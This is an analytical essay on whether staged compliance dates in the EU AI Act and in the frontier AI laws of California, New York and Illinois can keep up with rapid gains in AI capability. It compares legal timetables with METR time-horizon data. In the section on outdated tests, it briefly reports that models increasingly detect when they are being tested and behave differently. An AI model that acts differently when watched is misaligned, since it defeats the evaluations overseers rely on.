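# Can phased compliance timelines keep pace with rapid change in AI capability?

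## How staged compliance works, and the dates in current AI laws

A phased compliance timeline makes parts of a law binding on different dates after its adoption. Legislators have long used such timelines for chemicals and medical devices, and since 2024 for artificial intelligence. The European Union's AI Act, which covers most uses of AI, entered into force in August 2024 and will not apply in full until August 2028 at the earliest. Three US states, California, New York and Illinois, have passed narrower laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. New York and Illinois give developers a year or more before some or all of the duties start.

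Developers of these models release new ones every few months. Scholars of regulation use the term "pacing problem" for the claim that technology changes faster than the law that governs it. A staged timetable may worsen this problem because it adds years between when legislators settle a text and when anyone has to obey it. Whether it does depends on what the delay is for and which part of the rule becomes outdated in the meantime.

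### One law, several dates

A law legally exists from the date it enters into force. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, twenty days after the EU published it in its Official Journal, but no company had to do anything new that day. Each duty has its own application date, when the companies or public bodies it covers must start meeting it. The time between entry into force and the application date is the transition period. Sometimes there is also a separate enforcement date, when an authority can start to investigate and fine.

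News reports often confuse these dates. Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*, published in August 2025, said the Act came into force on 2 August 2025, a year after it actually did. One set of duties began to apply that day, those on providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, the Act's term for models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The report correctly stated that the European Commission could not penalise a provider for breaking the new rules until 2 August 2026.

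Suppose one developer released three models, all subject to the same articles of law. The first, released in July 2025, was on the market before the GPAI duties applied, so the developer has until 2 August 2027 to bring it into line. For the second, released in September 2025, the duties applied from the day of release, but the Commission could not issue fines until almost eleven months later. The third, released in September 2026, was subject to both the duties and possible fines from the day of release. By August 2027, the first model will be two years old and its developer may well have withdrawn it, leaving hardly any users when the grace period ends.

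The extra time for older models is a form of grandfathering, which means exempting products already on the market or giving them longer to comply. The AI Act goes further for high-risk systems, its category for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring and for AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, explains that a provider that has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the application date can keep selling units of the same type and model without new certification, as long as the design stays the same. A significant design change ends the exemption. A provider can therefore keep the exemption indefinitely by leaving an old design alone, but may lose it quickly if it updates its software often.

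Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed. The last date in the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) is 31 December 2030, which applies to AI components in the EU's own large-scale IT systems, such as its border and visa databases.

### Why legislators stage duties

Much of the delay exists because a law like the AI Act depends on institutions that have to be built. Each member state must designate authorities and pass its own law on penalties. Some high-risk systems also need a check by an independent testing body, which a government must first approve. Legislators therefore made the rules on testing bodies apply in August 2025, well before the requirements those bodies will test against. For 18 months from 27 July 2026, a stopgap in the 2026 amendment also lets bodies that governments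 had already approved under older product-safety laws assess AI in the products those laws cover, on certain conditions.

Technical standards also take time to develop. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as accuracy, robustness and protection against attack, are broad. Harmonised standards are European technical standards that turn these requirements into something engineers can test, and those who follow them are presumed to comply with the law. Without them, each company has to work out for itself what is good enough. Late standards were among the reasons the EU postponed the dates for high-risk systems in 2026.

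Staged deadlines also give companies time to change their own processes. Since August 2026 the AI Act has required providers of generative systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text as artificial. Legislators gave providers whose systems were already on sale four more months, so that they could adapt without disrupting the market. New York's legislators postponed their frontier AI law to January 2027, which gives developers more time to assess and meet their obligations, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

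Urgency is a reason to set earlier deadlines, and the EU's legislators took it into account. They made the prohibitions apply first, six months after entry into force. Companies can comply with a ban without a standard or a testing body, because they only have to refrain from doing something. But the Act's chapter on penalties did not apply until August 2025, so for half a year the bans were binding without fines under the Act to enforce them. The GPAI duties came next, a year before the Act's general application date. The legislators chose this earlier date in 2024 because general-purpose models were advancing and spreading fast, according to the Act's recitals, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* reproduces beside the original dates.

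### The EU AI Act's calendar

The European Parliament adopted its position on the amendment on 16 June 2026, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, took its decision on 29 June. The amending regulation bears the date 8 July. The EU published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties would otherwise have started to apply on 2 August.

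The table gives the main dates as they now stand. Most come from the amending regulation and the parts of Article 113 that it did not change. The date for older GPAI models comes from Eduverse's reproduction of Article 111(3) in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

| Date | What starts to bind | Months after entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Prohibited practices; general provisions such as definitions | 6 |
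| 2 August 2025 | Duties of GPAI providers, for models new to the market from that date; rules on national authorities and penalties | 12 |
| 2 August 2026 | General application date; enforcement of the GPAI duties, including fines | 24 |
| 2 December 2026 | Two new prohibitions on sexual imagery; marking of synthetic content by systems on the market before August 2026 | 28 |
| 2 August 2027 | GPAI duties for models on the market before 2 August 2025 | 36 |
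| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems, in uses that Annex III of the Act lists | 40 |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products, under the product laws that Annex I lists | 48 |

As of early December 2026, the bans and the GPAI duties apply, and the Commission can enforce the GPAI duties with fines. The high-risk requirements, which make up a large part of the Act, do not yet apply. Under the original Article 113, they were due on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The amendment postponed the first date by sixteen months and the second by twelve. It did not change the dates for GPAI models.

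Forecasts of when the Act would be complete also moved. In *AI Act implementation timeline*, written for the Parliament's research service, Marcelin and Killmayer (2025) expected the Act to take at least three years to come fully into effect. The European Commission's current *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028, four years after entry into force, as the date for the full roll-out of the main milestones. An earlier version gave 2 August 2027.

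The amendment removes machinery from the products to which the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's machinery regulation through delegated acts, which let it change non-essential parts of an EU law unless Parliament or the Council objects. Those requirements must also apply by 2 August 2028, so makers of AI-controlled machines face the same deadline under that regulation.

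### Three American state laws

The state laws are much shorter than the AI Act, and they share most of their definitions. Each defines a frontier model as one whose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, is above a threshold of 10²⁶. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A company that trains such a model is a frontier developer. If it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has further duties.

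The main duty in all three states is to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which describes how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The laws define these as risks that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

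California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), so developers had about three months to prepare. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework. All frontier developers must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

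New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It places nearly the same duties on the same two groups, but cuts the time for reporting an incident to 72 hours and requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement with a new state office. The first version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, was due to take effect after 90 days. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected when she signed it that it lacked "adequate specificity", and had agreed changes with the legislature. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* made those changes, rewriting the duties to resemble California's and replacing the 90 days with the 2027 date.

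The last of these laws is Illinois's SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it the first of them to mandate independent safety audits. From 1 January 2027, frontier developers must publish transparency reports and report incidents within 72 hours, and large frontier developers must also file a disclosure statement. From 1 January 2028, large frontier developers must also have a framework and pay for a yearly audit by an outside firm. A company that becomes a large frontier developer after that date has 90 days before the audit requirement applies.

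Only Illinois has real staging in its statute. In the other two states, the law enters into force and starts to apply on the same date, and any transition period runs from the governor's signature. The staging in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is a little odd, because large developers must use their transparency reports during 2027 to summarise the risk assessments they made under their frameworks, but Illinois does not require a framework until 2028. In practice the gap should matter little, because California already requires a framework from companies of the same size.

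That overlap helps to explain why California's law could take effect in three months when the EU's needed years. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the enacted text, in which the legislature found that the major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily. SB 53 made this practice compulsory and standardised it, which required no testing bodies or technical standards. Illinois added an audit, which depends on a supply of competent outside auditors, and allowed eighteen months from signature for it.

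### Scope, content and timing

People who call an AI law outdated on arrival may mean that it covers the wrong models, that it requires the wrong things of the right models, or that its requirements take effect only after the harm has occurred. These are problems of scope, content and timing, and a law can have one without the others.

The main weakness of a compute threshold is that it can cover the wrong models as AI changes. If a developer finds a way to reach a dangerous capability with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, its model falls outside all three state laws. A model above the threshold stays covered even after the frontier has moved far beyond it. California's legislators anticipated both possibilities. They wrote in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need more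 legislation. They also required a yearly review of the definitions, with the first due by 1 January 2027.

For content, the clearest example so far is one of the European Union's July 2026 changes to the AI Act. The Act's list of prohibited practices, which legislators settled in 2024, did not explicitly ban systems that generate intimate images of real people without their consent. "Nudification" apps then spread widely. The Act already applied to the companies offering them, as providers of AI systems. Parliament and Council added a prohibition on such systems, and another on systems that generate child sexual abuse material, citing technological and societal developments since the Act's adoption.

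Legislators sometimes revise the content of an AI law for reasons unrelated to advances in AI. The same amendment softened a duty on AI literacy. The original Act required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy; they now have to take measures to support its development. The legislators explained that a strict duty did not suit every kind of company and burdened small ones in particular. They did not cite advances in AI capability, and the duty would have suited small firms just as badly if models had not improved since 2024. Counting amendments is therefore a poor way to measure the pacing problem.

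A well-written rule can still apply too late. The ban on nudification systems became part of the AI Act on 27 July 2026 but applied only from 2 December. During those four months, the Act did not prohibit the apps, though other laws, including criminal law, may have done so. The delay is longer for the high-risk requirements. An employer that uses a biased hiring system in 2026 can do harm more than a year before the Act's own requirements on bias apply to the system's provider.

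Grandfathering can affect either the timing of a law's requirements or their scope. For older GPAI models, it affects timing, because they must comply by August 2027. A stand-alone high-risk system that a private company starts selling before December 2027 and leaves unchanged has no such deadline. It may never have to meet the requirements, which is a gap in scope.

Fixing one of these failures can make another worse. Applying a rule early leaves less time for harm to occur before companies must comply, but it may force them to comply before anyone has worked out what compliance should involve. The EU did the opposite when it delayed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems by sixteen months. The delay allows time for standards that could improve the content of the rules, but it also leaves people without the Act's protection against those systems for longer.

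## The case that long transitions leave AI rules outdated

Critics of long timetables also object to delays like this one because AI keeps changing before a rule takes effect. By the application date, the rule may describe a kind of AI that few companies still build. People would then get weaker protection than legislators intended.

### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

The argument draws on David Collingridge's 1980 account of a dilemma in controlling new technologies, summarised in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026). Early in a technology's life, governments can still intervene but cannot be sure what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is entrenched and hard to change.

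A long transition can mean that legislators settle the text early, when they know little about the technology's effects, while companies first have to comply late, after they have built products and habits around it. An employer that has used an AI system for recruitment for three years will find it harder to adopt a different one than an employer that is still choosing a supplier.

The term "pacing problem" comes from a later debate. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) collected essays on why law falls behind science. Gary Marchant, a legal scholar at Arizona State University, argued that technology was accelerating while legislatures, regulators and courts were, if anything, slowing down. He said this left some problems with obsolete rules and others with no meaningful rules. Andrew Askland's introduction used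 privacy as an example, arguing that regulations often address a "snapshot" of an information technology, which then diverges from the concepts in the text.

Marchant complained about how slowly institutions make and revise law. A transition period adds to that delay and can produce both results he described: no binding rule before the application date and an obsolete one after it.

Thibault Schrepel, a law professor at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, made a similar argument in *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act*, published in The Regulatory Review in November 2025. Responding to the Italian economist Mario Draghi's call for a pause in the Act, Schrepel argued that a pause would not solve the problem if the rules were just as rigid when it ended. He wanted the law to include triggers for its own revision. He called a "future-proof" AI Act an illusion and warned that a definition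 of AI that looked broad in 2025 might be irrelevant by 2027.

His best evidence is the history of the Act. The original design based a company's duties on the sector in which it used an AI system. Then came ChatGPT and other large language models, which people could use in almost any sector, and legislators had to add separate duties for general-purpose models. Tekla Emborg pointed out in *The EU's Pacing Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) that the Commission's 2021 proposal did not define general-purpose AI.

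That episode shows that a new technology can break a law's design within two years. It is weaker evidence against transition periods, because legislators were still negotiating and could repair the text before adopting it. Schrepel's warning about definitions is also hard to confirm so far. Legislators rewrote the definition of a "safety component" in the July 2026 amendment, but the European Union said the old wording was unclear and risked classifying too many systems as high-risk, and did not mention new technology.

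The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that over 100 experts helped to produce, states that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. It also describes an "evidence dilemma" that closely resembles Collingridge's. Policymakers who act on limited evidence may adopt ineffective or harmful measures, but if they wait for better evidence, they may leave society vulnerable.

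One of the report's observations supports the critics, although the report makes no policy recommendations and so does not argue for earlier dates. Bengio and colleagues note that new transparency and incident-reporting rules may give policymakers more of the information they lack. If so, postponing these duties also postpones the evidence that legislators need to improve the rest of the law. This argument is stronger for reporting duties than for most others, because a company can report an incident before anyone has agreed on a technical standard.

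### How old the AI Act's rules are when they bind

The Act's dates can show how much of a rule's age comes from drafting and how much from the transition. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and Parliament and Council reached a political agreement in December 2023, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enters into force* (2024). The formal steps took another eight months. According to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*, Parliament adopted the Act in March 2024, the Council endorsed it in May, and it was signed on 13 June and published on 12 July. It entered into force on 1 August.

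| Rules and period | Months before entry into force | Months after entry into force | Total | Share after entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk rules, from proposal to the original application date (August 2026) | 40 | 24 | 64 | 38% |
| Stand-alone high-risk rules, from proposal to the current application date (December 2027) | 40 | 40 | 80 | 50% |
| Stand-alone high-risk rules, from political agreement to the current application date | 8 | 40 | 48 | 83% |
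| GPAI rules, from political agreement to application (August 2025) | 8 | 12 | 20 | 60% |
| GPAI rules, from political agreement to enforcement (August 2026) | 8 | 24 | 32 | 75% |

The stand-alone high-risk rules will apply 80 months after the Commission proposed them, and the transition will account for half of that time. The postponement in 2026 raised the transition's share from 38% to 50%. Without a transition, the rules would still have applied 40 months after the proposal.

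But this way of counting probably overstates the effect of drafting. Negotiators could still change the text in response to new technology until they reached agreement in December 2023, as they did when they added the rules for general-purpose models. After that, they could change it substantially only by reopening the law. The high-risk rules will apply 48 months after the agreement, and 40 of those months fall after entry into force.

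It makes more sense to date the GPAI rules from the agreement, since the original proposal did not contain them. Enforcement came 32 months after the agreement, and 24 of those months followed entry into force. For these rules, the transition is clearly the larger cause of delay, although a provider that complied on time was following rules that were only 20 months old.

The starting point to use depends on which part of the rules might be outdated. The design of the high-risk rules, which sorts AI systems by their use, dates from the proposal, and the negotiators kept it and built around it. The wording of the duties dates from the agreement or later. A shorter transition would therefore greatly reduce the age of the wording but reduce the age of the design by a smaller proportion. Legislators also reopened the text during the transition, in 2026, and added the ban on nudification systems.

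### How far AI advanced in the same period

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, publishes a measure of progress that is easy to compare with a legal timetable. It estimates each model's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that researchers first estimate human times for a set of tasks, most of them in software and research. They then record which tasks a model completes, fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time, and find where the curve crosses 50%.

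The estimates have risen quickly. The newsletter Understanding AI gives 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, and 3 hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached 12 hours. That was twice the estimate for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which had come out two months earlier.

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November 2026. In it, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded that the abilities that matter for AI research and development are also getting harder to measure. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week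 is 40 hours, that length has grown about sixtyfold since o1, though the comparison is rough because METR has added longer tasks to its tests in the meantime.

Comparing these figures with the Act's timetable illustrates the critics' point. Negotiators agreed on the GPAI rules a year before OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning model". When the duties began to apply in August 2025, OpenAI's newest model could handle three-hour tasks. By November 2026, three months after the Commission gained the power to fine, the figure was about a week.

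The EU postponed the stand-alone high-risk rules by sixteen months, and the trend suggests how much the horizon could grow in that time. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 131 days since 2023, compared with about 197 days over the whole period it had studied. If the 131-day rate continued, the horizon would grow about thirteenfold in sixteen months. It would grow five- to sixfold at the slower long-run rate and about twentyfold at the 3.6-month rate. These are extrapolations, but even the slowest implies a large change within a single postponement.

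The measure's limits matter for regulation because it requires a model to succeed only half the time, and few employers would accept a hiring system that failed that often. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues gave a much lower figure for reliable performance. They found that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that would take a programmer roughly 30 minutes, up from less than 10 minutes the year before.

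Results also vary by type of work. Time horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, but METR (2026) found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight, partly because models perceive screens poorly. It estimated Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. A law that covers hiring tools, medical devices and border control deals with many types of work, and no single doubling time describes progress in all of them.

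Models that score well on tests can still fall short in a job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead Epoch's own index of capabilities.

### When a capability gain makes a rule outdated

A gain in AI capability, however large, makes a legal duty obsolete only if the duty relies on a fact about the technology that has changed. California's requirement that developers report critical safety incidents within 15 days makes as much sense for a model that can work for a week as for one that can work for 40 minutes. If anything, the requirement becomes more important as models become more capable. The duty to mark synthetic images also remains relevant, because it does not depend on how a model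 produces them.

Much of the high-risk chapter will also stay relevant as models improve. Better models may be more accurate or harder to attack, but a hiring system built in 2027 can still be biased, so the requirement to check for bias will still apply.

A legal duty becomes outdated sooner when legislators write a technical assumption into it. The usual example is compute thresholds, which rest on the assumption that the most capable models are those trained with the most computing power. Developers can now also improve results by letting a model use more computing power while it works on an answer, and Bengio and colleagues warn that this may make such thresholds less effective.

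Test methods also become outdated. METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was then using, and by late 2026 the leading models had passed that point. If a law had made those tasks the official test of a dangerous capability, the test would already have been of little use for those models. Bengio and colleagues also report that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and behave differently, which is a problem for any rule that relies on a fixed test before release.

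Rules can also fall short even when benchmark scores do not rise. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores hardly differed from those of more reliable models, so a regulator that watched only the scores would have seen no reason to act.

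The case against long transitions is therefore strongest for thresholds, prescribed tests and lists of covered uses, and weakest for general duties to assess, disclose and report. Most AI laws contain both kinds of provision, so a single figure for a law's age, such as 80 months, doesn't reflect that difference.

### What European experts expected

In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) asked specialists whether governments would keep up. They used a Policy Delphi, a survey in several rounds that aims to bring out the range of expert opinion and the reasons behind it. In April 2024 they invited 203 people from universities, think tanks, industry and EU institutions. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 the second. Only 12 took part in both, so there were 29 respondents in all.

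In the first round, 81% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast over the next ten years for governments to keep up, leaving gaps in regulation. Nobody thought it unlikely, and 86% called it undesirable or very undesirable. One expert observed that the AI Act had taken years to draft and that many people still thought it rushed. Another comment, echoing Collingridge, was that if governments wait until a technology is in wide use, the market may settle into an unsafe state that is even harder to change.

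Most of the panel expected governments in general to fall behind, but the experts were much less sure that the AI Act itself would. Asked whether its risk-based approach would prove future-proof as general-purpose systems improved, 34% thought it likely or very likely, 24% thought it unlikely or very unlikely, and 43% chose the middle of the scale.

One respondent wrote that the argument that regulation "necessarily lags behind innovation" is old and not universally true. The AI Act and the EU's data protection law are both technology-neutral: they regulate uses and effects without singling out a particular technology. In this respondent's view, regulation sets out the values that new technologies have to meet, so technology should adapt to the law. This is a good objection for duties such as non-discrimination, but it does not help much with a compute threshold, which describes the technology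 itself and can become wrong as the technology changes.

In the second round, respondents rated ways to keep the Act flexible and future-proof. Sufficient enforcement resources for the EU's AI Office and national authorities ranked highest, with 84% rating them as important. Updating the Act through delegated and implementing acts came next, at 78%, while a technology-neutral definition of AI received 61%.

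These percentages come from a very small group. The 81% in the first round represents about 18 people, only two first-round respondents came from industry, and only 14% of those invited took part in either round. The survey took place in mid-2024, before any of the Act's duties applied and two years before the EU postponed the high-risk rules. The question was about the pace of AI over a decade and did not mention transition periods. The study is decent evidence that European specialists take the pacing problem seriously, but not that they would have preferred shorter deadlines.

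### Earlier duties or fewer statutes

People who accept the pacing problem disagree sharply about what to do, and some want government to move faster. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) warns that long implementation delays may carry substantial risks, and notes that GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 launched fewer than 100 days apart. Its clearest example is the risk from interactions among many AI agents, which gets little policy attention although experts consider several sectors highly vulnerable to it. The release dates are less persuasive, because existing duties may all suit a new version of a model as well as they suited the old one.

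Emborg also wanted faster oversight. She saw two possible responses to the pacing problem, speeding up regulators or slowing down the technology, and concentrated on the first, which EU legislators could more easily control. She proposed giving the Commission wide powers to change which uses count as high-risk, and creating a strong central AI Office that would stay in close contact with developers. She acknowledged that this could reduce democratic legitimacy somewhat, but pointed out that Parliament and Council could still block the Commission's changes or take the powers back. She also suggested that the EU explore an emergency brake on highly capable AI.

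The American legal scholars Dickinson and Frazier (2025) start from the same mismatch but reach the opposite conclusion. *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, published by Lawfare, argues that policymakers are far more likely to go wrong by acting rashly than by waiting too long. It compares durable laws on specific AI technologies to pouring wet cement during an earthquake. If technology changes faster than legislators can learn about it, a detailed statute will probably contain mistakes, and it will be hard to remove because companies reorganise around it and some come to depend on it.

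Dickinson and Frazier cite a California rule on the flammability of furniture fabric that in effect became a national standard. Manufacturers spread flame-retardant chemicals across the country before the harm to health was understood. Dickinson and Frazier do not think broad wording solves the problem either. The US Copyright Act of 1976 protects works in any medium "now known or later developed", yet courts have struggled to apply it to works that people make with AI.

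They would rather rely on the common law, the rules that judges develop case by case. Courts can already apply defamation law to a chatbot's false statements, or ask whether an autonomous system that injured someone had a defective design. Where a statute is unavoidable, they want it to start only when the government can enforce it, and to expire unless legislators renew it. For them, the pacing problem can therefore be a reason to make duties take effect later.

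Much of the disagreement is about which mistake is harder to undo. Dickinson and Frazier worry that a bad law will never be repealed, while those who want faster action worry about irreversible harm or a technology too widespread to change. Recent experience suggests that AI statutes are less permanent than Dickinson and Frazier fear, at least in their early years. The EU amended the AI Act less than two years after it entered into force, and New York rewrote its RAISE Act within a year of the governor signing the first version. But in both cases, most companies had not yet had time to build their operations around the duties that changed. The furniture rule suggests that laws may be harder to change once companies have done so.

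Dickinson and Frazier concede that common-law courts are also sometimes slow, but consider this better than locking in errors. Bengio and colleagues are less confident that existing liability law will be adequate, because victims may find it hard to trace a harm to a particular design choice, and because developers, application builders and users share responsibility. Courts can also usually act only after someone has been harmed. That may be tolerable for defamation, where damages can repair much of the loss, but it is a poor way to handle the catastrophic risks that the state frontier laws address.

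## The case for staged timetables, and for rules that can be revised

Defenders of staged timetables accept that AI will change before a law applies. They argue that the delay allows time to prepare what the law needs to work, and that a well-drafted duty loses little in the meantime. Other writers accept staging only if regulators can change the rules after adoption, because nobody can know in advance which parts will turn out wrong.

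### What the delay buys

The AI Act's legislators scheduled the rules on authorities and testing bodies early because a regulator needs staff before it can supervise anyone. They also explained, in the paragraph reproduced in the European Commission's *Recital 179*, that a ban can influence other proceedings, such as civil lawsuits, before any authority enforces it. By that reasoning, an early duty can be useful before a regulator is able to enforce it.

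Both standards and national authorities were running late when the EU postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026. The EU said that keeping the original date risked significantly raising implementation costs, and that experience with the parts of the Act that already applied could inform the parts still to come. The duty on AI literacy, which had applied since February 2025 before it was softened, is a small example.

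Companies also want dates they can plan around. ITPro's *This closes a gap that has caused real uncertainty in the market* reported that industry welcomed the new timetable. That is weak evidence for staging, since companies have reason to like a later deadline.

A better argument for staged timetables is that duties might otherwise start before anyone knows how to meet them. If a regulator prescribes a safety test before researchers know which tests predict harm, companies will run the test and file the result without making anyone much safer. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares specific rules for frontier AI, such as a requirement to follow a named test protocol, with principles, such as a requirement that systems be safe and secure. Specific rules give developers more certainty and are easier and less expensive to enforce, but they encourage box-ticking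 and become outdated more quickly than principles do.

Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, having regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers apply them, and urgently building up regulators' expertise. They say the rules should probably become more specific over time. Under this approach, a broad duty can start before the detailed methods exist, yet the EU postponed its broad high-risk requirements largely because the detailed standards were missing.

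The EU's defenders can reasonably reply that Schuett and colleagues assume developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty, and say that a more rule-heavy approach might be better if their assumptions are wrong. A frontier developer with a large legal department can probably work out what "safe and secure" should mean for its models, but a small company that sells recruitment software may not be able to, and the high-risk rules cover both. Broad duties also need a more capable regulator than a numerical limit does, because someone has to judge whether a company's interpretation is good enough. Without that regulator, companies largely judge their own compliance.

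### Duties that state an aim

Defenders of staging add that a law can state an aim and leave technology to meet it, as one respondent to the 2024 Delphi survey argued. Such a duty should survive a long transition. *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2016), the International Risk Governance Council's report on its London conference, gives the example of British traffic law, which holds cyclists to a general standard of due care that people can reinterpret as culture and technology change. American traffic rules are more detailed and leave less room for reinterpretation.

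At the same conference, Granger Morgan of Carnegie Mellon University described an outdated rule. When engineers did not fully understand how cast metal behaved, regulators required manufacturers to use extra metal in cast parts. Engineers now understand casting well, but the requirement remains. Morgan warned that a similar rule for 3D-printed metal parts would eliminate many of the technology's benefits.

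The EU's 2026 ban on "nudification" systems shows how legislators can write an aim into an AI law. The ban covers systems designed to produce intimate images of people without their consent. It also covers other systems that foreseeably and repeatably produce such images, if the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The EU explained that safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably work. The standard therefore rises as safeguards improve, without an amendment, whereas a list of required filters would soon have become outdated.

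But this flexible standard came only after legislators had noticed the problem and added the ban. Broad drafting keeps an existing duty current but helps much less with a risk that no duty covers yet.

### How the AI Act changed during drafting

General-purpose models were a risk of that kind when the Commission proposed the AI Act. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, responds to the common criticism that ChatGPT's arrival in November 2022 surprised the negotiators and proved that regulators are always one product cycle behind. He calls this account incomplete. Risto Uuk heads European policy and research at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, and helped to shape the Act's provisions on general-purpose models. He knows the history well, but he has a stake in how people judge the result.

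The Commission's proposal of April 2021 regulated AI systems by their use, so a system that screened job applicants would face strict duties and a spam filter would not. According to Uuk, his institute and others warned in a public consultation that August that the proposal did not account for models that could be used across these categories.

Governments in the Council took up general-purpose AI in November 2021, under Slovenia's presidency, and their first response to the gap in the Act's coverage was to make it explicit. The draft text in Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) left such systems outside the Act unless someone used them in combination with a high-risk application. Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act* also describes it as an exclusion. Uuk's description of this episode as the first hint that general-purpose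 AI might need its own treatment is therefore generous.

France reversed this in May 2022. Its draft deleted the Slovenian article and brought in general-purpose systems that "may be used as high risk AI systems" (Open Future, *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope*, 2022). The Council of the EU (2022) proposed "proportionate and tailored" duties and expected providers to cooperate with the companies that built final products on their systems. The duties still depended on possible high-risk uses, so the draft kept the 2021 design but extended it.

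By late 2022 the member states had agreed that providers of general-purpose systems should have some obligations. They left the Commission to adapt these obligations through implementing acts, which set out in detail how a law applies, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations*. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at about the same time, had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

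In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed a separate, tiered set of duties for "foundation models", which are trained on very large amounts of data and adaptable to many tasks. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, call this the first draft to take full account of general-purpose AI (GPAI). GPAI was among the most controversial subjects in the final negotiations, which ended on 8 December 2023 after a 36-hour session. The negotiators dropped the term "foundation model" and settled on duties for GPAI models.

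Under the final text, every GPAI provider must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. Providers must also write technical documentation and give information to companies that build on their models, unless the model is open-source and does not pose systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate and run adversarial tests on them, protect them against cyberattacks, and report serious incidents. The presidency of the Council of the EU recognised that duties on models would need more centralised oversight than national authorities could give, and proposed the AI Office to provide it.

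Gstrein and colleagues write that ChatGPT's popularity surprised EU legislators, which sounds closer to the critics' account than to Uuk's. But the two accounts can both be true, because the Council was working on general-purpose AI a year before ChatGPT, while legislators placed duties on the models themselves only after its release. Uuk accepts that ChatGPT made the problem politically impossible to ignore.

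His history shows that EU institutions can redesign a law while they are still negotiating it. It doesn't show whether they can do so after adoption, when someone has to propose a new law and persuade both Parliament and Council to pass it. If OpenAI had released ChatGPT in the summer of 2024, the Act would already have been finished, without the chapter that ChatGPT helped bring about.

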